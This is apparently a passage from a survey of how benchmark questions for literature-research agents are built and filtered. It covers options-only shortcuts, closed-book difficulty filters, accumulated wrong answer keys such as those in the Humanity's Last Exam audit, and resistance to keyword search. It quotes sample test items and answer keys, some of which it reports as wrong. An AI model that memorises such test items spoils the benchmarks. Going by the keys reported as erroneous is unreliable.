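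Researchers disagree about what a high options-only score means. The traditional reading is that the benchmark is faulty because its options give away the correct answer. But a capable model may instead infer the question from the options and answer it. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four items of household waste: used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow clue. Or it might notice that only the can is easy to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer from what it knows about waste.

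Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that this second kind of success is often harmless. They tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Without seeing the question, all the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering raised these scores in only 15 of 36 cases, and longer reasoning added little.

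The researchers then read 180 samples of the models' written reasoning on ARC and sorted them by strategy. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other samples, the model recalled facts, rejected options that were false on their own, looked for patterns or guessed the missing question. Shallow reasoning was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer, compared with 9% if it chose a wrong one.

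Those two numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model may choose its answer first and then infer the question from it. Suppose a model picks the soda can just because it is a drink, and then has to guess the question. It will look for a question that "soda can" answers, and recycling is an obvious candidate. A model that picks the medicine will guess a different question. Guesses would then match the real question more often after right answers, even if no model used its guess to choose an answer.

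The 2024 study avoided part of this problem by having the model guess the question from the options and then answer its own guess. In 43 cases on ARC, LLaMA-2 guessed a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the correct option. In 42% of these cases, its guess had the same meaning as the real question. This shows that models can recover some questions from the options, though LLaMA-2 is much weaker than the models of 2025.

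Reasoning records may also leave out what determined an answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked for this in several ways. In one check, they planted obvious clues, such as duplicate options, and found that the models mentioned them. The researchers still treat the records as soft evidence.

How much the dispute matters depends on what the test is for. In a science exam, a model that infers the question from the options and answers it has shown some knowledge of science. But if the test is meant to measure whether an agent can find and read a paper, the model has reached the correct answer without using the paper. Suppose the moss question offers four explanations of why plants without gene C die, and only leaking membranes makes biological sense. A model could infer the subject and choose the right explanation without opening the botanists' paper. The question would then fail as a test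 of reading, even if its options had no flaw in style.

### BenchMarker's attempt to separate the two

BenchMarker is a set of automated checks for multiple-choice tests. One check tries to tell whether models that answer without seeing the question are using shallow clues or inferring the question from the options. Three strong models each choose an answer from the options alone, then write down what they think the question was. GPT-5 compares each guess with the real question. A question counts as having a shortcut if the models choose the correct answer but guess the wrong question. People agreed with GPT-5 on 82% of 271 test cases, while calling every case harmless would have matched their judgement on 64%.

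The check makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The models chose the correct answer for 83% of its items without seeing the questions, but only 6% of the items counted as having shortcuts. Many of the options are complete statements, so a model that can tell which one is true hardly needs the question. Across the twelve benchmarks in the audit, the shortcut rate ranged from 4% to 23%. These figures are rough, since the paper reports 14% for HellaSwag in one place and 31% in another.

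The check can miss real clues because the models choose an answer first and guess the question afterwards. If a model picks the key for a shallow reason and then finds a question to fit it, that choice is counted as harmless. This may have happened with TruthfulQA. In a separate BenchMarker check, it was the only one of the twelve benchmarks in which many keys stood out because they had the most in common with the other options.

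Luck causes the opposite error, where a question without a shortcut is counted as having one. As with AgentHop's filter, if three models guessed blindly, a majority would pick the correct option on about 16% of four-option questions. Their guesses about the stem would presumably be wrong, so these questions would be counted as having shortcuts. With three options, as in SocialIQA, the figure is 26%, and BenchMarker reports 23% for that benchmark. The models don't always guess blindly, but luck could account for many of the cases.

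Ten models averaged about the same on questions with shortcuts as on other questions, and removing those questions didn't change the models' ranking. This is surprising, because a shortcut should make a question easier. If many of the shortcuts were lucky guesses, that would also explain this result, since those questions would contain no clue to make them easier.

BenchMarker's largest findings are about how questions are written. It checks each question against 19 rules that teachers use, such as having plausible distractors and stating the problem clearly in the stem. Questions from student exams broke far fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or machines, and every HellaSwag question in the sample broke at least two. SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from language models, had the fewest flaws of the benchmarks not drawn from exams. When Balepur and colleagues removed all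 questions that broke two or more rules, some models moved up or down two places in the ranking.

### Do repairs work?

The simplest repair is to delete questions that models can answer without the stem, but this can also delete good questions that a model guessed correctly. If a pipeline drops every four-option question that one model answers correctly in a single attempt, it loses a quarter of its sound questions to luck alone. O'Brien and colleagues deleted a question only if three models all answered it correctly, which would happen by blind guessing for just 1.6% of questions. This rule rarely deletes good questions by accident, but it keeps questions with clues that help only one or two of the models. Judging from the published figures, the three models still scored about 34%, 29% and 27% without the stems on the 868 remaining questions.

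Those scores are low partly because the researchers had just removed 405 of the models' successes. A different model might do better on the same 868 questions. On ARC, for instance, Song and Park's three small models averaged 40.5% without the stem, while GPT-5 scored 55.7% in the other study. The samples and prompts differed, but the comparison fits Balepur and colleagues' 2024 finding that larger models tended to score higher when given only the options. Newer models may be able to answer questions that the models used as a filter could not, so testers need to repeat the test with each generation.

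Rewriting keeps the question but can create new faults. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger show this with a question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, and Gemini chose the glass bottle instead, because the other three heat or preserve food. The options still had an odd one out, but it was now a wrong option. This lowers options-only scores without making the question a better measure of chemistry.

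Rewriting questions automatically can remove some flaws but introduce others. In the BenchMarker study, Balepur and colleagues told three language models which flaws had been found in TruthfulQA's questions and asked them to correct the questions. The share of questions that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

They also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. Average scores fell from 79% to 63%, but the estimated share of questions with shortcuts stayed at 12%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the key is "zero", but a model had added the distractor "does not change", which is also correct. Models that choose this distractor lower the average score even though their answer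 is right. A pipeline that rewrites options should therefore check for second right answers as well as rerun the options-only test.

A third approach is to produce all the options in the same way, as the 2024 study recommends, so that the key doesn't differ in style from the distractors. Using one author isn't enough if, as in AgentHop, that author sees the right paper only when writing the key. A model that hasn't been told which option is the key could rewrite all four to the same length and level of detail. A verifier would then have to check that the key still matches the paper and that the distractors are still false.

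Unlike these repairs, one arrangement does not depend on which models the tester tries. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger recommend pairs of nearly identical questions with the same options, in which a small change to the stem changes the answer. The idea extends to sets of four. Suppose the botanists found that gene A controls the moss's leaf shape, gene B its colour, gene C its recovery from drying and gene D its number of spores. An agent can write four stems and give each the same four options, so that every gene is the correct answer exactly once. A model that sees only the options cannot tell which of the four questions it is answering, so it will average 25% however capable it is.

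This works only if the tester presents the questions separately, since a solver that saw them together could use each answer once and find the last by elimination. The paper must also have several findings of the same kind, and each gene must be clearly wrong for the other three stems. Most papers probably won't offer such findings often. The method also doesn't prevent a model that can read the stem from remembering which gene the moss needs.

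## How do pipelines remove questions that models can answer from memory?

A model that cannot infer the correct answer from the options may still have memorized it. If gene C became famous after the botanists published their paper, a model can answer the moss question without opening the paper. To remove such questions, pipelines give each draft to a few solvers as a closed-book test and drop the drafts they answer correctly.

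The developer has to choose which solvers to use, how many attempts they make, how many correct answers remove a draft, and whether solvers may decline to answer.

### Choosing solvers and counting votes

*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) bases its questions on biology papers, and agents must answer them by analysing the data behind the papers. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet attempt every draft question. The pipeline drops a multiple-choice question if both models answer correctly. It drops a written-answer question if a judge model scores both answers above 3 out of 5. The judge's published instructions allow only partial credit for facts that seem to come from general knowledge instead of the data. If the filter used the same instructions, a model answering from memory would seldom score above 3, so the pipeline would keep some questions that models could answer from memory.

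LitTraceQA tests whether agents can find AI papers and the evidence in them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LITTRACEQA*, had a GPT model, a Claude model and a Google model try to answer the draft questions from memory. Of the 4,978 questions the researchers kept, 3,080 had no correct answers from the models and 1,898 had only one. The pipeline therefore dropped any draft that at least two models got right.

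*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) applied the same rule with GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and removed 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%). Its questions are about long, fictional case files on crime, medicine and finance generated by a program, so no model could have remembered the answers. The correct answers must have come from luck, general plausibility or clues in the questions. A closed-book test cannot distinguish these from memory, although an options-only test can help.

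Two other projects used more solvers. For KINA, which has 899 questions from 261 disciplines, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, kept only drafts that at least three of five leading models got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was stricter, requiring that every model get a question with a short written answer wrong and that at most one get a multiple-choice question right. The project tested questions with images on four models and text-only questions on six.

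The table shows how these rules would treat two kinds of four-option question. In the third column, no solver knows the answer, so all of them guess. In the last column, each solver knows enough to be right 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that the solvers succeed or fail independently.

| The pipeline drops a question if... | Used for | Unknown question lost to lucky guesses | Well-known question kept |
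|---|---|---|---|
| both of two solvers are right | HeurekaBench | 6% | 36% |
| at least two of three are right | LitTraceQA, RECON | 16% | 10% |
| at least three of five are right | KINA | 10% | 6% |
| at least two of six are right | Humanity's Last Exam (text-only) | 47% | 0.2% |

A rule that catches nearly every question the solvers can answer from memory also discards many good questions, but adding options reduces that loss. With the ten options that KINA uses, it would discard fewer than 1% of the questions the solvers can't answer from memory, compared with 34% with five options, the fewest that Humanity's Last Exam allows. Real solvers also learn from much of the same text and tend to recall the same facts, so a second or third solver adds less than the table suggests.

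Luck also affects the labels on the questions that remain. If three models guess among four options, the chance that exactly one is right equals the chance that none is. LitTraceQA has 3,029 multiple-choice questions, so guessing alone could account for about 1,500 of the 1,898 that exactly one solver answered correctly, which makes that label weak evidence of what the solver remembered.

Letting solvers decline helps only if wrong guesses lose points. In RECON's main evaluation, a model may decline, and a wrong choice on a question with one correct option loses 0.2 points. If declining scores zero, a blind guess among four options still averages 0.10 points (0.25 − 0.75 × 0.2), so guessing scores better than declining. The penalty would have to be one third of a point to bring that average down to zero. Removing the options for the closed-book test also makes lucky guesses rare, though a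 model may then fail to recall an answer that it would have recognised in a list.

A pipeline can also keep the questions that a solver gets right and record the result. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describes the data behind a family of open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). A deliberately weak model attempts each question that requires several long documents, and the pipeline stores its success or failure as a difficulty label, so users can choose their own threshold. For tasks based on proofs in machine-learning theory, a "shortcut probe" tries to satisfy the automatic checker with a guess or with something the task already states. If the probe succeeds, the pipeline tightens or rejects the task.

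### Scores after filtering

A model that helped to filter a test will score badly on it however much it knows about the subject, so its score doesn't measure that knowledge. Suppose a model always answers 600 of 1,000 drafts correctly, answers another 200 correctly half of the time, and never answers the last 200 correctly. It would score 70% on the whole set. If the pipeline removes every draft the model answers correctly in one closed-book attempt, about 300 remain, and the model would score about 17% on them the next time. If the model gets four attempts and a single success removes the draft, about 212 remain and its score falls to 3%.

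The first results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this pattern. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%, and all four had served as solvers. The small reasoning model o3-mini, which had not, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. It may have been better at them, but it also benefited because nobody had removed the questions it could answer. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

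Like options-only tests, a filter goes out of date. Later models may have trained on the source paper or a leaked copy of the test, and they may be better at working out answers from partial knowledge. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the exam's text-only questions about a year after its release. HeurekaBench's two solvers, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old models, so its filter gives little indication of what an agent built on a model from late 2026 could answer without the data.

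Testers can deal with this by rerunning the closed-book test on every model they evaluate and publishing the result beside the score with tools. GPT-5.4 scored 78.9% on LitQA2 with a literature search tool, which is much easier to interpret alongside the 17.6% it scored from memory. A filter can't replace that comparison, because it reflects only what a few earlier models could answer from memory.

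### Papers from after the training cutoff

Developers can avoid many questions that models could answer from memory by using only papers that appeared after a model's training data ended. Selecting papers by date requires no solvers and never removes a good question because a solver guessed correctly.

Using recent papers protects against recall only temporarily. HeurekaBench uses papers that *Nature* and *Cell* published in 2024 and 2025, and Panigrahi and colleagues call this a partial safeguard. Newer models may well have been trained on those papers. A finding may also be older than the journal's publication date, since many biologists post a preprint months earlier and a new paper may repeat an old finding.

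If models answer from memory, their scores should fall on questions from papers that appeared after their cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) looked for such a drop in *Beyond Memorization*, using 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 on the preprint server arXiv. Language models picked out theorems with a single definite answer and turned them into questions. The pipeline discarded any question that seemed to need fewer than six steps of reasoning, which left 1,643. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, then answered them.

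The researchers found no significant drop around the cutoffs in either subject. Earlier studies had found drops on Olympiad mathematics and programming problems taken directly from public sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recall alone is not enough when a theorem is rewritten as a problem with many steps, so having seen the paper helps a model little. They recommend such rewriting over merely collecting new questions at regular intervals.

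That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. One published question is about sequences that only rise or only fall within fixed limits, and asks for a formula for how far along such a sequence one may have to go to find a stretch where it barely changes. The source theorem states that formula outright, so a model that remembered the theorem could answer without any intermediate steps. Another possible explanation is that the models haven't memorised most of the papers. A typical preprint appears in few places, while many websites copy Olympiad problems and their solutions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask about the same theorems both directly and in rewritten form, and see whether only the direct version shows a drop.

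The study could also have missed a modest effect. It averages about 63 questions per month, or about 380 in the six months on each side of a cutoff. For a model that gets half right, a difference of up to seven percentage points between the two periods could be due to chance.

The result means that a pipeline can't rely on a paper's recent date alone to remove easy questions. A recent date rules out memory of the paper itself, but a question can be easy for other reasons, and a question from an older paper may be just as hard to answer from memory. A closed-book test would show whether general knowledge is enough to answer a question from a recent paper.

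### Trivia and knowledge worth testing

The closed-book test favours questions about trivial details. Review articles, textbooks and later papers repeat important findings, so models learn them and the test removes questions about them. A question about how many minutes a sample spent in a centrifuge is kept because other writers had no reason to repeat that detail.

One of LitTraceQA's sample questions covers two papers on methods for controlling robots. The solver must give the improvement in success rate reported in each paper and the number of real-world tasks it covers. The correct answers are 28% over twelve tasks and 42.5% over four. All three closed-book solvers got the question wrong, with guesses such as 25% over four tasks, but this shows only that they had not memorised a pair of percentages. The question is a reasonable test of finding and copying numbers, although an agent can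 take the first pair of numbers from an abstract, which LitQA2's rules would forbid.

Another sample question asks for the headline improvements in three papers, one on matching photographs to 3D scans, one on searching for 3D objects, and one on searching for videos. Each paper measures improvement differently, so a researcher learns nothing from comparing the three numbers. All the solvers fail the question, and answering it requires all three papers, but it doesn't require understanding any of them.

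A reviewer can ask what would change if the answer were different. Biologists would study another gene if the moss needed gene D instead of gene C, but nobody would do anything differently if the botanists had spun the samples for nine minutes instead of ten. An obscure number can still matter, such as how long a pharmacist may keep using an opened ampoule of medicine, because a patient's safety may depend on it.

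Humanity's Last Exam explicitly allowed trivia, precise historical details and local customs, as long as experts accepted the answer. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Failing such questions doesn't show that a model reasons badly, although specialists in bird anatomy may care about this one.

A closed-book test doesn't remove dull questions, so a pipeline needs a separate check for them. DR PIXEL, for example, keeps a draft question only if a reader of the abstract might ask it. The K2 Team uses some of these questions to train models to decline to answer. In one of *K2-Horizon*'s pipelines, a language model reviews each factual question and changes the expected answer to "I don't know" if the real answer depends on a particular source or moment, such as the calories in one product. A difficulty filter might keep the same question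 as a hard one, even though it is sensible for a model without tools to decline.

### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

A difficulty filter keeps both hard questions and questions with wrong answer keys, because solvers fail both. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 draft questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. If a strong solver answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key, the filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 with wrong keys.

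- Of the 950 sound drafts, the solver gets 855 right, so the filter keeps 95.
- Of the 50 drafts with wrong keys, it gets none "right", so the filter keeps all 50.

Of the 145 questions in the finished test, 50 (about 34%) have wrong answer keys, although the writer's error rate was only 5%.

In general, if a share *w* of drafts have wrong keys and the solver answers a share *a* of sound questions correctly, the share of wrong keys after filtering is *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)). Better solvers make the problem worse, because they leave fewer sound questions to dilute the errors:

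| Solver's accuracy on sound questions | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

As models improve, a developer who keeps filtering against the best ones will therefore collect more errors unless the drafts become more accurate or much harder. Real solvers sometimes match a wrong answer key, either by luck or because they make the same mistake as the writer, which lowers these figures a little.

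A second test, which gives a solver the source, can remove most of the wrong keys. The pipeline keeps a question only if solvers fail without the source and succeed with it. Suppose that a solver with the paper answers 95% of the sound questions correctly and matches 10% of the wrong keys. About 90 sound questions and five faulty ones remain, so the share of wrong keys falls from 34% to 5%. DR PIXEL and AgentHop both combine tests in this way. The benefit depends on the solver making different mistakes from the writer. If the solver repeated the writer's mistakes often enough to match 40% of the wrong keys, 18% of the remaining keys would be wrong.

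The source of the answer keys also matters, because filtering can raise the share of questions with wrong keys but does little harm when hardly any keys are wrong to begin with. In RECON, a program computes every answer from the structure of the invented case, and a language model only turns the case into prose. When Moharir and colleagues had students answer 200 of the questions, the majority disagreed with the key on 27, but none of those keys proved wrong on closer review.

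### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam had most of the conditions that lead to this problem. Writers competed for a $500,000 prize pool and earned co-authorship of the paper for any accepted question, but they could submit only questions that the solvers answered incorrectly. Reviewers did not have to verify the full explanation of an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

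FutureHouse found many of the questions puzzling, so it audited the text-only ones in chemistry and biology. It used its own research agents and human experts to compare each answer and explanation with published work. FutureHouse found that 29% of these questions had answers that directly conflict with evidence in peer-reviewed papers, and Jin and colleagues give the margin of error as 3.7 points. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of checked questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

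Two of FutureHouse's examples have very different faults. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the key is oganesson. The question is trivia, and the key is doubtful because physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and predictions suggest that it would be a solid and perhaps too reactive to count as noble. The other question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The key is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard as setting that limit for vials and requiring immediate use for ampoules. A set of online slides can give the impression that the one-hour limit applies to both. A model would score higher by repeating this error than by reading the standard correctly.

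The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper. Before release, they had audited two samples of 200 questions with experts from US research universities and let the question writers respond. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. From the second, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. Their later figure of 18% comes from a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which they ran in response to FutureHouse. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one expert disagreed, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's setting.

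Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how each group counted. Phan and colleagues argue for using several reviewers and letting the question's writer reply, because in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. This is a good argument against trusting a single reviewer. But the writers also had a reason to defend their questions, and even the organisers' figure of 18% is high enough to matter for a test whose early scores were below 14%.

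Their other two arguments are weaker. They say that some answers come from the writers' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify in the literature. If so, nobody else can tell whether those answers are right. They also say that the key to some multiple-choice questions is only the most plausible option, and that reviewers should judge it that way. Only 24% of the exam's questions are multiple-choice, so this can't explain much of the disagreement.

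The filter could have produced such figures even if the writers were fairly careful. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts to defeat the solvers, and about 13,000 questions succeeded. If each attempt was a separate draft and questions with wrong answer keys always defeated the solvers, an error rate of about 3% among the drafts would be enough to give the 15.4% that the organisers found. This is only a rough illustration, because writers probably revised and resubmitted many drafts.

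#### Later corrections

The organisers opened a bug-bounty programme for error reports, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would update regularly. The most thorough later check came from Alibaba. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts review the stem, key and explanation of all 2,500 questions, and had several models attempt each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections. The questions ended up in three groups:

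- 668 were correct as they stood.
- 1,143 passed after revision.
- 689 remained uncertain, often because they needed expertise or sources that the checkers lacked.

The 1,143 include questions where only the explanation was wrong, so they are not a count of wrong keys. The published scores give a better estimate. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole text-only set and 38.04 points on the questions with a revised stem or key. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones made up about 26% of the set, and the scores of four other models give the same share. Some of those revisions fixed only wording or notation, but some of the 689 uncertain questions may still have uncorrected wrong keys.

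One of the wrong keys was for a question about a way to speed up language models, in which one model drafts text and another decides how much of it to accept. The question asked what share the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 100%", on the grounds that small rounding differences in the hardware can make the two disagree. The key was corrected to exactly 100%, which is the share in theory. Models that gave this textbook answer had been marked wrong under the original key.

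On the questions with a revised stem or key, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% after revision. That is higher than its score of about 40% on the rest, as one would expect if many of the revised questions had passed the original filter because of their errors. Part of the gain may be artificial, though, because models also suggested repairs, and the experts may have favoured keys that models agree with.

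Zhai and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence was strongly associated with errors in the stem or key. This suggests an easy check for any pipeline with a difficulty filter. If several strong solvers confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key, a person should review the question before the pipeline accepts it as a hard one.

Jin and colleagues built a similar precaution into KINA after blaming the faults in Humanity's Last Exam on that exam's incentives. Two experts review each draft that passes the difficulty filter, and the better reviewer earns a bonus if the work is good enough. When a later check flags a question, an agent searches the web for evidence against its explanation, another agent revises it, and a person reviews the result. About a third of the questions needed at least one such round after experts had approved them.

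## Can a question resist keyword matching and web search?

A question that models cannot answer from memory may still be easy for an agent with a search tool. The moss question could be easy to search for in three ways:

- *Matching words.* The stem repeats the paper's wording, so a program that only compares words can pick out the right passage.
- *A revealing search result.* The headline of the press release gives the answer away on the results page.
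- *A published answer key.* Someone has posted the test online, and the agent finds the stem with the recorded answer beside it.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Rewriting the stem in everyday language makes it less similar to the paper's wording, but may make it more similar to the press release's. Rewording doesn't help much once the answer key is online.

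### How word matching works

BM25, the formula that ranked the right passage first for two-thirds of LitQA2's questions, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) explains that rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction offsets the advantage of long passages.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages and *n* of them contain a certain word. In a common version of the formula, the word's weight is ln(1 + (1,000 − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)). If the word occurs *f* times in a passage of average length, it adds its weight multiplied by 2.2*f* / (*f* + 1.2) to the passage's score. One occurrence adds the full weight, two add about 1.4 times the weight, and no number of occurrences adds more than 2.2 times the weight.

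Take the query "Which gene does the moss need to recover from drying?" and a passage that includes the sentence "The moss could not recover from drying without gene C." The words they share might have these weights:

| Word | Passages that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| the, from | nearly all | about 0 |
| gene | 300 | 1.2 |
| moss | 20 | 3.9 |
| recover | 10 | 4.6 |
| drying | 5 | 5.2 |

The passage scores 14.9 if each word occurs once, while a passage from another paper that mentions moss three times and a gene once scores 7.3.

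If the query becomes "Which gene keeps this plant alive after it loses its water?", only "gene" still matches, so the right passage scores 1.2, the same as hundreds of others. But the query no longer identifies the plant. Adding the species name would fix that and make the passage easy to find by keyword again, because a word that appears in only one passage has a weight of 6.5, more than any word in the table.

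### Why generated questions echo their sources

A model that writes a question usually has the passage in its prompt, and reusing the passage's terms is the easiest way to stay accurate. Many scientific terms also have no good synonym. *Generating Synthetic Documents for Cross-Encoder Re-Rankers* (2023) found a similar overlap when ChatGPT wrote answers to queries. Those answers shared slightly more words with the queries than people's answers did, and the keyword-search method BM25 retrieved them more easily.

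A model told to paraphrase can still write questions that keyword matching solves. *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (Khalighinejad, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2026) introduces arXivDoc, a test in which a search program has to find the one right paper among 8,210. GPT-5.2 wrote the queries from passages, figures and tables, with instructions to paraphrase and to avoid anything that keyword matching could solve. It then rewrote them to make sense without the paper. The researchers ran BM25, a keyword-search method, on each query and dropped it if the source paper came up in the top five results, which removed roughly 40% of the queries.

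The filter has a side effect, because vague queries pass it easily. One query asked about "the rate of change of the parameter over time" without saying which parameter, so it matches no paper in particular. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 check whether each remaining query made sense alone, and then people edited or removed more of them:

| Queries about | After the BM25 filter | After the check for clarity | After human review |
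|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 761 | 525 | 229 |
| Figures | 650 | 159 | 100 |
| Tables | 2,648 | 280 | 218 |

Nearly nine in ten of the table queries that BM25 failed to match were unclear. A word-matching filter keeps questions that are too unclear for anyone to search for, just as a difficulty filter keeps questions with wrong answer keys. Human edits can also bring back words from the source, so a pipeline should run the filter again at the end.

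Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, do repeat their filter. They had a model write questions about Wikipedia articles and rejected any question that shared a run of four words with its source passage or had a ROUGE-L score above 0.35. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text. The moss query and the sentence about gene C have ten words each and share the series "the moss recover from drying". That is half of each text, so the score is 0.5 and the query would be rejected. But a ten-word question copied entirely from a 100-word passage scores only 0.18. For long passages, most rejections therefore come from the four-word rule.

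Another model call then paraphrased each question, and the new version had to pass the same two tests. BM25 still ranked the right passage first for 36.3% of the 951 final questions, and for 22.7% of questions that human readers had asked about language-technology papers. The two collections differ too much for a clean comparison, but the first figure shows that removing shared phrases helps little. BM25 ignores word order, so a few rare words are enough for it to find the passage.

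*OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes a stricter instruction for the model to avoid both names and rare words from the source. Names still appeared at rates of 1.7% to 6.4%, depending on the task.

### What an agent types into the search box

These filters test the stem as written, but an agent can search with different words. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents search 200,000 scientific papers. When they gave one agent different search tools, BM25 did about 30% better than two tools that use language models to match texts by meaning, because agents broke the questions into short keyword queries, which suit BM25.

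For the question about the plant that loses its water, an agent might search for "desiccation tolerance gene moss", supplying the technical terms that the question writer had removed. Passing a BM25 filter therefore shows only that a search for the question's own words fails. A fairer check, which would still take little compute, would be to have a model write several keyword queries for each question and run BM25 on all of them. DR PIXEL's filter goes further and lets an agent make four tool calls.

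### From "Google-proof" to 96%

The best-known attempt to write questions that resist a web search is GPQA, whose full name includes "Google-Proof". It has 448 four-option questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with full web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Experts in the field scored 65%. A harder subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when the test came out.

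OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 96.0%. Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

The non-experts had access to all the information they needed, but they didn't know the field well enough to search for it or understand what they found. Leading models know the field, and testers usually give them GPQA without any search tool. "Google-proof" accurately described what those people could do with a search engine, but the questions could still be easy for a system with an expert's knowledge.

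BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, instead uses questions whose answers should be hard to find but easy to check. An invented example is "Which paper about a desert moss has one author who has published a cookbook and another who was born on a lighthouse island?" Checking a given paper takes a few searches, but finding the right one could mean looking up hundreds of authors. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the 1,266 questions and confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve them. Later benchmarks have kept the rule. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which covers Korean topics, also requires an answer that is unique and will not change over time.

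Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoHoSearch* that the best scores on BrowseComp rose from 30% to over 90% in barely ten months, and OpenAI gives 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It probably helped the agents that the answers are easy to check. A person may give up after two hours of looking up authors, but an agent can keep trying candidates and recognise the right one when it finds it.

Models can also answer some questions from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without any tools, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the answer. That model's score fell to 8.0%, and all the others also did worse than they had without search. The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and search only to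 confirm it. The misleading documents left in the collection could also have led the models to abandon answers they knew.

The same researchers had people write 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. The answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question or a trivial rewording of it. The researchers also had three people try each question, and dropped it if any of the three solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every agent scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets.

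This is the clearest evidence that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for agents. If developers say that a question resists search, they should also say which agent tried it and when, which tools it had, and how many searches it could make.

### Describing something without naming it

BM25 gives names a lot of weight, so pipelines often obfuscate them by replacing a name in the stem with a description, as SciResearcher does when it removes an anchor. The description can reveal too much or be so vague that it fits something else.

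#### Too little obfuscation

Zheng and colleagues publish a SciResearcher question whose description is too revealing. It asks for the best conditions for splitting a linker, a molecule that joins a tag to a protein so that chemists can fish the protein out and then release it. The linker is called DADPS. Instead of naming it, the stem gives three properties:

- Chemists using it can reproducibly identify about twice as many cysteines (a type of amino acid) as with linkers made from azobenzene.
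- It leaves a residue of 181.1 daltons, the unit for the mass of molecules, on the protein.
- It causes no unwanted modifications.

The correct answer is 10% formic acid for two hours at room temperature. A solver should have to identify the linker from a 2019 paper and then find the conditions in a 2022 paper. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the properties form a "highly distinctive fingerprint", so an expert could recognise DADPS and skip the first paper. An agent that doesn't could search for the mass, because a rare number works much like a name in a keyword search.

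Human reviewers found no shortcut in 82% of a sample of SciResearcher's questions about findings. That was its lowest score on the three criteria they used.

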